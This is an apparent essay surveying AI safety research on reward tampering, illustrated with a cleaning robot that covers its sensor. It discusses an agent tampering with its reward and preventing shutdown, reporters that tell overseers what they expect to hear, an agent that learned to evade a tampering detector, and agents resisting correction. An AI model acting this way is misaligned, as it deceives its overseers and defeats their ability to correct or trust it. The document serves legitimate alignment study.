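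The table shows what happens to four hypotheses when the robot covers its sensor and gets a reward of 1 while the floor stays dirty.

| Hypothesis | Predicted reward with the sensor covered | After the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The reward will equal the cleanliness of the floor | 0 | Refuted |
| The reward will equal the sensor's reading | 1 | Survives |
| The reward is meant to report the cleanliness of the floor | None | Survives, and this reward was an error |
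| The reward is meant to encourage a high reading | None | Survives, and this reward was correct |

For the first two hypotheses, evidence can quickly overturn a strong opinion. Suppose the robot starts out 99% sure that its reward will equal the floor's cleanliness, and gives the sensor's reading the other 1%. If its reward tracked the floor, a dirty floor might still bring a reward of 1 about once in a thousand tries because of some glitch. The robot covers its sensor once and gets 1. By Bayes's rule, the probability that its reward equals the sensor's reading is now

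(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

The same experiment does not help the robot choose between the last two hypotheses. If it was 99% sure that the reward was meant to report on the floor, it should still be 99% sure, because a reward of 1 through a cloth is equally likely under both hypotheses.

The argument by Cohen and colleagues therefore depends on what the agent does with its rewards. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent counts every reward as correct and tries to get more. The experiment teaches such an agent how its reward works, which gives it good reason to drop the distal model. It needn't be mistaken about what the designers wanted, because it isn't trying to find that out. An agent that treated rewards as fallible evidence of the designers' wishes would learn that a cloth can fool its sensor, but would still be left with both of the last two hypotheses. It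 would be in the position Everitt and colleagues described, where only its starting assumptions favour one world over the other.

No observation can refute the idea that the reward itself is the goal, but none can refute the intended idea either, if that idea is about what the reward means. The experiment counts against the intended goal only when the agent treats that goal as a prediction.

There are also more than two models to choose from. The number passes through software that recognises digits, then along a wire and into the computer's memory, before the agent uses it in its calculations. The paper doesn't distinguish between the number the camera sees and the number in the wire. In the interview with Hear This Idea, a host asked why the agent wouldn't just change a number in its own memory, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that it might, but it would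 still have to stop people from shutting it down afterwards.

### Doubts about the assumptions

The hosts objected to Cohen that many trained systems have never formed a hypothesis about their reward. They cited the AI researcher Alex Turner, who argues that trained agents do not aim at reward, and compared training to breeding dogs. If a breeder picks the best performer from each litter to breed from, the dogs get better at the task, but no dog has to know it is being selected, let alone want to be.

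Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to learn during each game what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as information about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubted that an agent could collect far more reward than any human without trying to.

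This is a good reply for agents that must keep learning their goals as they go, but a weaker one for agents that finish learning before anyone uses them. The agents that ran past the coin in the experiments by Langosco and colleagues were pursuing something that had coincided with reward in training, and they received no further rewards that might have corrected them. Cohen thinks agents will be less capable if they become convinced of one hypothesis when their past experience fitted several. Even if that is true, people may still build such agents.

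A related objection is that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people have that as their goal. Cohen thinks evolution is too slow to be a good comparison. Sperm banks, for example, haven't existed long enough to change what people want. A training algorithm with a model of the world could invent such situations and correct an agent's behaviour before they arise.

Cohen acknowledges that the third assumption fails in some simple settings. A chess program could hypothesise that it gets reward for winning, or that it runs on Earth, in a computer that people could tamper with, and gets reward when that computer registers a win. The first hypothesis is so much simpler that a rational program wouldn't use a move to test the second. A test would also be hard to design, because the program can only move pieces. Cohen expects the difference in simplicity to shrink for agents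 whose work already requires them to understand cameras and computers.

To rule out the proximal model, one of the hosts suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that this would require a signal, such as a button. The proximal model could then become "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which would still fit everything the agent has seen, including the examples with the paper. This model is more complicated than the original, though, and Cohen was interested in whether enough exceptions of this kind could make an agent ignore it.

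Suppose the robot starts with even odds between two models, then halves the odds of one for each extra bit needed to describe it. Twenty extra bits would reduce that model's probability to about one in a million. By the robot's calculation, it would still have reason to test the model if more than about 4.2 million rounds remained, which is seven weeks at one round per second. This assumes that a failed test loses only one round of sweeping. If the owner would scrap a robot caught with a cloth, the robot would have much less reason to test.

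The second and fourth assumptions also have exceptions. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second by assuming the worst about anything it hasn't tried. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce such an agent by accident. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards violates the fourth, since it has little time to benefit from what it learns.

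Cohen doubts that an agent too weak to take over the world would tamper with its reward, because people would notice and switch it off. That seems too optimistic if people don't check. Osei's simulated robot, for example, hid dirt under rugs with no plan for dealing with the owner.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Designers might give up on reward signals and have the robot learn what people want by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour leaves a similar tie. They split a person into a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, good and bad. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

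*p*(R) = π

Suppose a robot's owner has time to clean one room each evening and always chooses the kitchen over the attic. Each row of the table fully explains her choice.

| How she chooses | Value of a clean kitchen | Value of a clean attic |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the more valuable room | 1 | 0 |
| Overlooks rooms she can't see from the sofa | 0.5 | 1 |
| Picks the less valuable room | −1 | 0 |
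| Cleans the kitchen whatever its value | 0 | 0 |

A helpful robot cleans the kitchen if the first row is right, cleans the attic if the second is right, and keeps the kitchen dirty if the third is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every policy is compatible with every reward function, because a planner can always ignore the reward function and produce the policy anyway, as in the last row. More observation wouldn't help, since the theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Unlike a change of units, this ambiguity affects what the robot should do. They use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that an observer who acts on a compatible reward function may still incur at least half of the greatest possible regret.

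When explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that this doesn't single out the sensible one. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, and a program that does this needs only a few more lines to add that she values nothing. Such an explanation is therefore about as short as any can be.

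They also showed that simplicity can't clearly separate an explanation from its opposite. If −*p* is a planner that treats every value as its negative, then

(−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R)

For every account in which the owner likes a clean kitchen and mostly acts sensibly, there is another of almost the same length in which she hates a clean kitchen and mostly acts against her wishes. This is similar to the mirror world, except that the reversal is in her reasoning instead of the robot's sensor.

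The weakest part of their case is the claim that sensible explanations are much longer than silly ones. They argue that a sensible explanation must include a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to include how much of each price was a mistake. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about which choices are mistakes.

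All of this shows that a sensible account is long, but the shortest account of someone's behaviour may be long too. If people's brains really contain something like values and a flawed planner, describing those parts could be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture and say their arguments for it are mostly qualitative.

The result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. A preference for simpler accounts might still help a little. If reversing an account took five extra bits, the original would be favoured by 32 to 1. But a difference that small could depend on the choice of programming language, and even a 3% chance that a robot had all of its owner's wishes backwards would be worrying.

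Scientists can often ignore ties of this kind. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use. The explanations of the owner's evenings also make the same predictions about her, but the difference between them matters because the robot also has to decide which room to clean, and they imply different answers.

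Every day, people work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which values are likely and what behaviour is reasonable. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone. They compare the problem to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the person's values as the "ought".

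### Asking the machine

If a machine has more information than its designers about the state of the floor, they could try asking it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, explain why this might not work. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions involve tampering with the cameras. The predictor's internal calculations may register the tampering even though the video it predicts looks fine.

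To extract this hidden knowledge, the designers train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions in ordinary language. Two very different reporters could pass this training. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes them using two networks of linked probabilities, one representing the predictor's picture of the world and the other a human's. The direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The human simulator converts only the observations, then works out what a person would conclude from them.

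Suppose the cleaning robot's owner is in another room and can see only the sensor's reading. She asks whether the floor is clean.

| What happened | What the owner sees | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot swept | A high reading | Yes | Yes |
| The robot did nothing | A low reading | No | No |
| The robot covered the sensor | A high reading | No | Yes |

If the training examples are all like the first two rows, both reporters get perfect scores. Their answers would differ on the third row, but the owner can't tell that row from the first. If it got into the training examples by accident, she would mark "yes" as the right answer, and training would penalise the direct translator for correctly answering "no".

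The human simulator might also be easier for training to find. A direct translator has to translate the predictor's model of the world into ours, and the two may be nothing alike. A simulator needs only a model of how people interpret what they see. This is a concern but not a proof, because nobody knows how complicated the translation would be. Giving the owner a second camera would help in some cases, but a simulator could also learn what she would conclude from two cameras.

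Contestants looked for some other feature that would distinguish the two reporters. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. A simulator's answers depend only on things that would affect what a person sees, so they should vary less. But a simulator could pass this test by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who saw a high reading would think there was a 95% chance that the floor was clean and a 5% chance that a cloth was over the sensor. The simulator could pick between those two answers at random in the same proportions. Its answers would then vary without being any more informative about the floor.

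In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate the problem using causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions and the variables in its environment affect one another. They define honesty as accurately reporting one's beliefs, and warn that a trained agent could naturally generalise to giving answers that people would judge to be true. In this report's terms, human approval of an answer is X and honesty is Y.

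Unlike the robot in the mirror world, the predictor may have all the evidence it needs about the floor, but its designers can't tell which reporter they have trained. This is more hopeful in one way, because the missing information exists inside the machine. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites research that supports this. Language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found patterns in the models' internal activity that track whether statements are true, without using examples labelled true or false. The paper proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, and labelling each evaluator, so that people can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. Whether that works depends on what the model learns from the labels, because no evaluator in the training examples is ideal.

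## Designs that let an agent represent the target

A machine can hold a lot of information about the floor in a form that nobody knows how to use as a goal. AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser in Armstrong's argument for orthogonality, is the extreme case. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing them, and a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. It drops the programs that conflict with what it has received so far, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward according to the rest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent can expect more reward on average across all computable environments, weighted in this way, though another agent might do better in a particular environment.

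*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. If AIXI's designers wanted it to make diamonds instead of maximising reward, they would have to replace the reward in its calculation with a count of diamonds. Diamonds seem easy to define, and Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures them by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

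The designers couldn't give AIXI a goal about diamonds themselves, because nothing in its programs is labelled "diamond". They know what a program's outputs mean, since these have to match the signals from AIXI's webcam, but they have no general way to interpret what goes on inside the program. One program might model every atom in the room in an unknown format. Another might simulate a whole universe in which a civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will show next. No known rule for counting diamonds would work on both. The designers could reward AIXI for seeing pictures of diamonds, but then it would take control of the webcam and show it such pictures.

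Arbital discusses restricting AIXI to programs that simulate worlds made of classical atoms, the kind physicists believed in before they discovered the nucleus. The designers could then write the number of diamonds directly into its goal. But our universe isn't made of classical atoms. The simplest explanation this agent could find for the results of quantum experiments would be an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, that simulated quantum physics and fed the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the number of diamonds in the imaginary universe around that computer rather than in ours.

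A sensible agent that learned nuclear physics would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. When Arbital published its page on this problem, nobody had proposed a formula for doing this, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. The agent would also have to judge whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than carbon-12, counts as carbon. It couldn't necessarily ask its programmers, because it might have learned to recognise them as things made of classical atoms. The trouble could start even without new physics, as soon as the agent found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

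Taylor used changes like this to argue that learning makes goals drift. In this case, the goal stays exactly as the designers wrote it but stops referring to anything in the real world.

### Agents that can fake their own senses

Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A teacher shows an AI various objects and says which are strawberries, but the AI receives only pixels from a webcam. It could learn a sensory goal, about the pixels, or an environmental goal, about the things in the world that cause them. Both goals fit the lessons equally well, just as both of Cohen's models fitted the number on the box, but an AI with the sensory goal might put a photograph of a strawberry in front of its webcam. To test any proposed solution, the article suggests building a system that learns its goal from examples and can fake its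 own sensory input, then showing that it still pursues the real object.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would falsify their own observations if they could. They imagined giving several variants of AIXI a "delusion box", which sits between the agent and the world and lets the agent alter its observations however it chooses.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
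|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | High reward | Gives itself a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Does not use it consistently |

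The argument about the first agent is a short calculation. Suppose the agent gives the box a probability P of existing, and would earn an average reward of *r* without using it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P*r* + (1 − P), if we generously assume that the agent could earn a perfect 1 in a world that had no box. The first quantity is larger when

P > 1 / (2 − *r*)

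A robot that earned 0.8 by sweeping would therefore use the box once it was 83% sure the box existed, if not sooner. Exploring would let it become that sure. The goal-seeking agent values a goal less the longer it takes to reach, so it prefers the box whenever faking success takes less time than reaching the goal.

The reinforcement learner can falsify its reward and leave its other observations alone, so it may still know exactly how dirty the floor is. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the real environment. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids this because it can learn little from a box that shows only what the agent has programmed it to show.

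Ring and Orseau call these results "arguments" because most are not complete proofs. The argument about knowledge-seeking strictly applies only to an agent that already knows how its environment works, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They also considered an environment that can rewrite an agent's code. In a simplified version of that environment, the reinforcement learner's best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive, because surviving is enough to keep the learner's reward at 1.

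Hibbard says in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the knowledge-seeking agent's resistance may depend on the box being unable to produce random output, which would keep surprising the agent. Most designers don't want an agent whose only goal is knowledge, so in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) he looked for a remedy that would suit ordinary goals. He started from his own case. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, and he believed they were resting in the kitchen. He cared how they were and judged this from his mental picture of the house, not from what he could see.

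Hibbard proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate its utility from the model. For the cleaning robot, this means multiplying each probability by the cleanliness of the floor, *y*, instead of the reading, *x*:

E[U | π] = Σ P(*x*, *y* | π) × *y*

Covering the sensor is then worth 0 because the robot predicts a dirty floor, while sweeping is worth 0.8. This robot recognises the gap in all three senses.

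The formula works only if the robot's model contains something recognisable as *y*. Hibbard's agent starts with descriptions, such as text or images, and looks for structures in its learned model that match them. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. So designers must know something about the environment in advance, which seems reasonable for robots that work in houses. Hibbard supported the proposal with two simple examples and did not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

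The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard points out that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard doesn't count this against his proposal, because agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways than self-delusion.

### Removing the reason to tamper

Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed that an agent won't replace its utility function if it foresees the effects of doing so and judges them by its current function. But some utility functions would still lead a robot to cover its sensor.

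*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats two kinds of tampering as separate problems. An agent can tamper with its reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, or with the information that program receives, for example by covering a sensor.

Designers can draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Designers can rule out a reason to tamper with something by removing every such chain. A remaining chain doesn't prove that the agent will tamper, since the influence might be too weak to matter or might not raise the reward.

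A small grid world illustrates the first problem. The agent is supposed to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area, but its reward function starts out wrong and rewards it for pushing rocks there. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two special tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

| Design | How it judges a plan | What it does |
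|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the rewards it will actually receive | Sets both tiles to pay, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Present function, foreseeing changes | By its present reward function, knowing that its later self may follow another | Leaves the tiles alone but avoids the user |
| Present function, ignoring changes | By its present reward function, as if it would never change | Neither touches the tiles nor avoids the user |
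| Direct learning | By the reward the user intends, with the user's corrections as evidence | Visits the user early, then collects diamonds |

The second design avoids the obvious kind of tampering but resists correction, because a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. The third design accepts correction because it plans as though correction could never happen. This makes it slightly short-sighted, since it might put itself somewhere that leaves it unable to reach the next goal it receives.

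These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that nothing else in the world reacts to it. If other agents could read it, an agent might change its reward function to look more trustworthy. The results also assume that the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force. The second design further assumes that changes to the function reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might provoke a correction just to learn from it.

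In one imagined case of tampering with information, an agent tapes small pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. One remedy is a reward function that takes into account everything the agent has done and seen. It could reward only a particular sequence of moves that brings a real diamond to the goal. Such a function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably achieves the task, but anyone who could write it could usually program the behaviour directly.

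The other remedy builds on Hibbard's idea and bases the reward on the agent's internal beliefs. It requires a reward function that interprets those beliefs correctly, and an agent whose observations at least sometimes show whether it is making progress. The first requirement brings back the problem of the two reporters, because designers have to find the part of the agent that represents whether the floor is dirty, rather than one that represents what a person would conclude from the camera.

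### Feedback from somewhere else

In their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, which lets an agent in one situation learn the value of another. They attribute much of the corruption problem to agents learning about a situation only while they are in it. For example, a robot that learns about the shower only by standing in it gets no evidence that its sensor is broken there. With decoupled feedback, a person could carefully evaluate a situation the robot isn't in, or the robot could watch what people do or learn from stories about what they value.

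Suppose the feedback is unreliable in at most *q* states. The agent can learn the true reward of any state if it gets reports on that state from one state it knows to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states. In the earlier example of ten rooms, at most two rewards were wrong, and the agent could still settle in one of the worst rooms. If at most two rooms distort the feedback, reports on each room from five different rooms are enough, because at least three must be right and will agree. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent then learns all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and that its average loss per step falls towards zero.

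This works because the distortion depends on where the agent is, not on what the feedback describes. That assumption is reasonable for a sensor that fails when wet, but much less so for human error, since people who share a mistaken opinion of the shower will repeat it in every room. Without some limit on the distortion, an agent can't tell accurate feedback from feedback that is consistently wrong everywhere, just as it couldn't tell a world from its mirror image.

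Uesato, Kumar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). At each step, the agent chooses one action to take and separately chooses another to ask its supervisor about. Training uses only the supervisor's answer.

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner gives sweeping an approval of 0.8 and covering the sensor an approval of 0, and a cloth adds 1 to any answer that arrives while it covers the sensor. If the robot always asks about the action it is taking, covering scores 0 + 1 = 1 and beats sweeping. Now suppose the robot chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, and the cloth is on 30% of the time. The average answer is then 1.1 for sweeping and 0.3 for covering. The cloth raises both by the same amount, so sweeping keeps its lead of 0.8. The theory requires tampering to raise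 all answers equally. A trick that raised only the approval for covering could defeat the method.

Uesato and colleagues tested it in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback passed through pairs of blocks. The distance between the two blocks in a pair stood for a number, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing them.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
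|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The best decoupled agent moved the blocks no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from moving them. But much of the improvement came from learning from approval, with the agent considering only the next answer. Such an agent tampers when it happens to pass a block but doesn't seek one out. Separating the action the agent asks about from the action it takes then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%. With a second decoupled method, the rate was 12%.

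The detector had seemed excellent when the experimenters tried it on an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to alternate between two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off.

The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so the results show what happens when the supervisor's judgement is good. Training doesn't steer the decoupled agent towards the blocks, so the agent doesn't need to recognise the gap. For the same reason, the agent has no particular motive to put a block back if something else knocks it over.

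### Treating the reward as evidence

Another approach is to give the agent the goal of doing what its designers want and let it treat the reward function they wrote as evidence of what that is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava. But the robot could reason that Alice tested her function only in places without lava, where a penalty for lava would not have changed its behaviour, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she thinks lava is harmless.

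Formally, the robot assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(proxy | true aim) ∝ exp(β × V)

V measures how well the robot would serve the true aim in those situations if it followed the proxy. The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing proxies. The robot then uses Bayes's rule to infer the likely aims from the proxy.

In their simulations, the training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, while 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. Robots that reasoned in this way went onto lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors agreed in training but later disagreed about lava, which looked like a target to one and like grass to the other. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. All the robots did worse when the reward depended on a program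 that classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The program sometimes misclassified lava as a target, which misled the literal robots. The others had more difficulty inferring the likely aims, because they reasoned from behaviour that had been planned using the program's classifications.

The robots needed caution as well as uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had them choose routes that would score well under every plausible aim. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers thought it would be better for the robot to ask its designer.

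The cleaning robot can apply the same reasoning to its sensor. Suppose it considers two possible aims, a high reading and a clean floor, and gives the first a probability of *p*. Covering the sensor is worth 1 if the aim is a high reading and 0 if it is a clean floor, so its expected value is *p*. Sweeping is worth 0.8 either way. The robot covers the sensor only if *p* is above 0.8.

If its designers tested it in rooms without cloths, both aims would have led them to choose X, so their choice tells the robot nothing about which one they had. A robot that started with even odds would stay at 0.5 and sweep. But suppose it starts at 0.9. It reaches for a cloth, and a person objects. The robot thinks there is a 95% chance of an objection if clean floors are the aim and a 5% chance if readings are. By Bayes's rule, *p* becomes

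(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

Covering is now worth only 0.32, so the robot sweeps. It changes its plan because the objection is evidence about its goal, whereas a robot whose final goal was X would care about the objection only if the person might do something that lowered the reading.

The agent also has a reason to want to hear objections. Its expected value is 0.9 if it covers the sensor without waiting for a reaction. Waiting raises this to about 0.97, because there is a 14% chance that the agent will hear an objection and sweep instead. Uesato and colleagues list this as an attraction of such methods, since an agent that is unsure what its designers want has an incentive to keep their feedback reliable. But they note that accurate estimates of uncertainty, which decoupled approval doesn't need, are hard to get from neural networks.

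### Priors, learning rules and pointers

The robot's good behaviour depends heavily on the initial value of *p*. If *p* had started at 0.999, one objection would have lowered it only to 0.98, and the robot would still have covered its sensor. A second, independent objection would have lowered it to 0.73. If *p* had started at exactly 1, no number of objections would have lowered it.

The true aim also has to be among the possibilities the robot considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists a prior over possible rewards as an assumption of its method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if their robot could describe terrain only by adding up amounts of red, green and blue, probably none of the rewards it could consider would be close to the right one. Their simple model of designers leaves out systematic mistakes.

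The rule for learning from evidence can be wrong as well. Suppose the robot treats a round without an objection as evidence that covering is fine, using the same 95% and 5%. This is reasonable while its owner is watching. Now suppose she objects, *p* falls to 0.32, and the robot then works for one round with the door locked. Her silence in that round isn't evidence, because she can't see what the robot does. If the robot's rule ignores the door, *p* goes back up to 0.9 and the robot covers its sensor. The lack of objections has become a new proxy X for Y, which is still what the owner wants.

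An agent can't easily discover that its rule for inferring the intended reward from evidence is wrong. Everitt and colleagues (2021) explain that an agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from its own data how evidence relates to that reward. Designers have to supply the rule. One common choice is to assume that people act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but that assumption doesn't hold for evidence the agent has tampered with. Even with the right rule, an agent that has a strong incentive to learn what people want might interrogate them by force.

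A more basic difficulty is that the robot needs concepts to represent the possible aims. The calculation above assumes that it has a concept of a clean floor close enough to ours. John Wentworth calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. People's values are about things in their own picture of the world, many of which they can't observe directly, and an AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

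*The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that learns a person's values by showing them snapshots of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one of those worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country the person rarely thinks about. They probably wouldn't notice it in the snapshots, so they would rank that world about as highly as one without a genocide, although they would much prefer the second. *The pointers problem distilled* explains that an AI relying on such rankings would be optimising people's estimates of their values. It would give no weight to suffering that nobody could see.

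Predicting people's reactions more accurately wouldn't solve this. A follow-up essay, also called *The Pointers Problem*, describes a hypothetical AI that uses a perfect model of human judgement to choose among options. The AI would find the options that look best to people, which may not be the best ones.

This problem is probably more serious for some targets than for others. A household robot has to predict where dirt will be, so its model is likely to contain something close to our idea of a dirty floor. We have less reason to expect a close match for happiness or fairness, since people themselves disagree about what those are.

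### Aiming at a good evaluation

Alex Turner thinks it is a mistake to try to make agents aim at evaluations. Turner imagines a mother who can choose what her son cares about. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. Only the second goal would give him a reason to look for ways to fool her.

Suppose designers build an AI that proposes plans for making diamonds and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the AI's goal is a high grade, it will search for plans that the grader overrates. Turner considers this a large error in the AI's goal, because someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an AI that loved high grades would not. The AI wouldn't need to tamper with any equipment. Even if the grade were what Einstein would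 have thought of the plan after careful study, the AI would look for plans that would have fooled him. Turner is about 95% confident that people won't manage to train a grader that is secure against an AI of comparable intelligence.

The argument concerns what the agent wants once it is trained. Turner does not object to grading an agent during training, when rewards shape its habits, and suggests using those rewards to produce an agent that cares about diamonds directly. Such an agent would still evaluate its plans, much as people do, but it would do so to get diamonds, so it would not want to find the plan that its own judgement most overrated.

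Part of the case for Turner's view was that an agent that pursues grades works against itself, with one part trying to trick another. In an online discussion, a critic replied that this makes sense only if the agent can think "my grader is mistaken". AIXI can't think this about its reward, because its reward isn't a report on anything else it cares about. A defender of Turner's view conceded the point.

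The critic then said that an agent that wanted diamonds could reflect on its concept of a diamond, just as other agents can reflect on their graders. It might find a cheaper process that left impurities in the stones, and have to work out how impure a stone could be and still be a diamond. The defender answered that this agent would be trying not to fool itself, whereas an agent that wanted only grades would be glad to find a flaw in the grader.

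The defender seems right about what the two agents want, but it is less clear that this makes one design safer to attempt. The defender argued that designers who aim an agent at grades have to give it that goal and also build a grader it can't fool, while designers who aim it at diamonds only have to give it the goal. The critic answered that teaching an agent to care about diamonds requires judging its behaviour accurately, and that anyone who can do this already has a good grader. The defender thought it might be enough to understand why the agent chose a plan, without being able to evaluate the plan.

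The game-playing agents ran past the coin even though their reward in training was exactly what the experimenters intended, so accurate grading may not be enough for the direct approach either.

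## Knowing what was intended and pursuing the proxy anyway

An intelligent system would probably realise what its designers had meant, as people often point out when they first hear that an AI might pursue the wrong goal. But it might not treat this knowledge as a reason to change its plans, like the cleaning robot that knows the floor under its covered sensor is dirty.

A superintelligence could understand a wish perfectly well and still cause a disaster because it has a different goal. A well-known argument about a genie leaves out this possibility. According to the argument, if someone asked a superintelligent genie to fulfill their values and the result was a disaster, the genie must have been too stupid to understand the wish, too weak to carry it out, or malicious. A superintelligence is neither stupid nor weak, and nobody made this one malicious, so the disaster could supposedly never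 happen.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes this view to Yudkowsky. In its example, programmers give a superintelligent AI the goal of making humans happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Yudkowsky expects that such an AI would listen to people's protests and understand that its programmers now saw the goal as a mistake. It would carry on anyway, because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers wanted. In steps, the argument runs:

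1. A highly intelligent agent can work out what people want, because this helps it predict them.
2. It chooses between plans according to its own final goal.
3. What people want affects that choice only if the final goal refers to it, or if people could help or hinder the agent.
4. Therefore an agent with some other final goal can know what people want and serve them only when that is useful.

Critics of orthogonality would object to the second premise, since they think some knowledge can change an agent's goals. The argument doesn't refute their view. It shows only that understanding what people want isn't enough by itself to make an agent want the same thing.

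Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, made a different objection. If a machine were so confused that it took "maximise human pleasure" to mean a dopamine drip for everyone, it would misunderstand too much else about the world to ever become powerful. This is a good objection to stories in which a brilliant machine tries to follow an English instruction and misreads it. But the AI in Yudkowsky's example isn't trying to follow an instruction. Its programmers call its goal "making humans happy", but the goal they built into it may be something like a high level of dopamine. It can understand the English phrase as well as anyone and still correctly identify the plan that produces the most dopamine.

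### Asking for what was meant

If knowing what people meant isn't enough, designers could give the agent the goal of doing what people meant. Everything it learned about people's intentions would then help it choose what to do.

The traditional worry about this plan is that designers have to install the goal before the system is intelligent enough to understand it. A simple program can't follow the instruction "when you are clever enough to understand what we want, start wanting it", because it can't yet understand the instruction. The programmers have to describe what they want using signs the program can already detect. If those signs are slightly wrong, the system may become a superintelligence that knows exactly how its programmers should have described their wishes, but by then it will judge any correction by the goal it already has. More intelligence would help it achieve almost any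 goal, so it has a reason to become more intelligent but no similar reason to become friendlier to its programmers.

This worry seems much less serious for language models, which learn a great deal about what people mean from human writing before anyone trains them to follow instructions. Designers therefore don't have to define "what we meant" in code. They still have to get the model to pursue it, and training may reward a different goal just as much.

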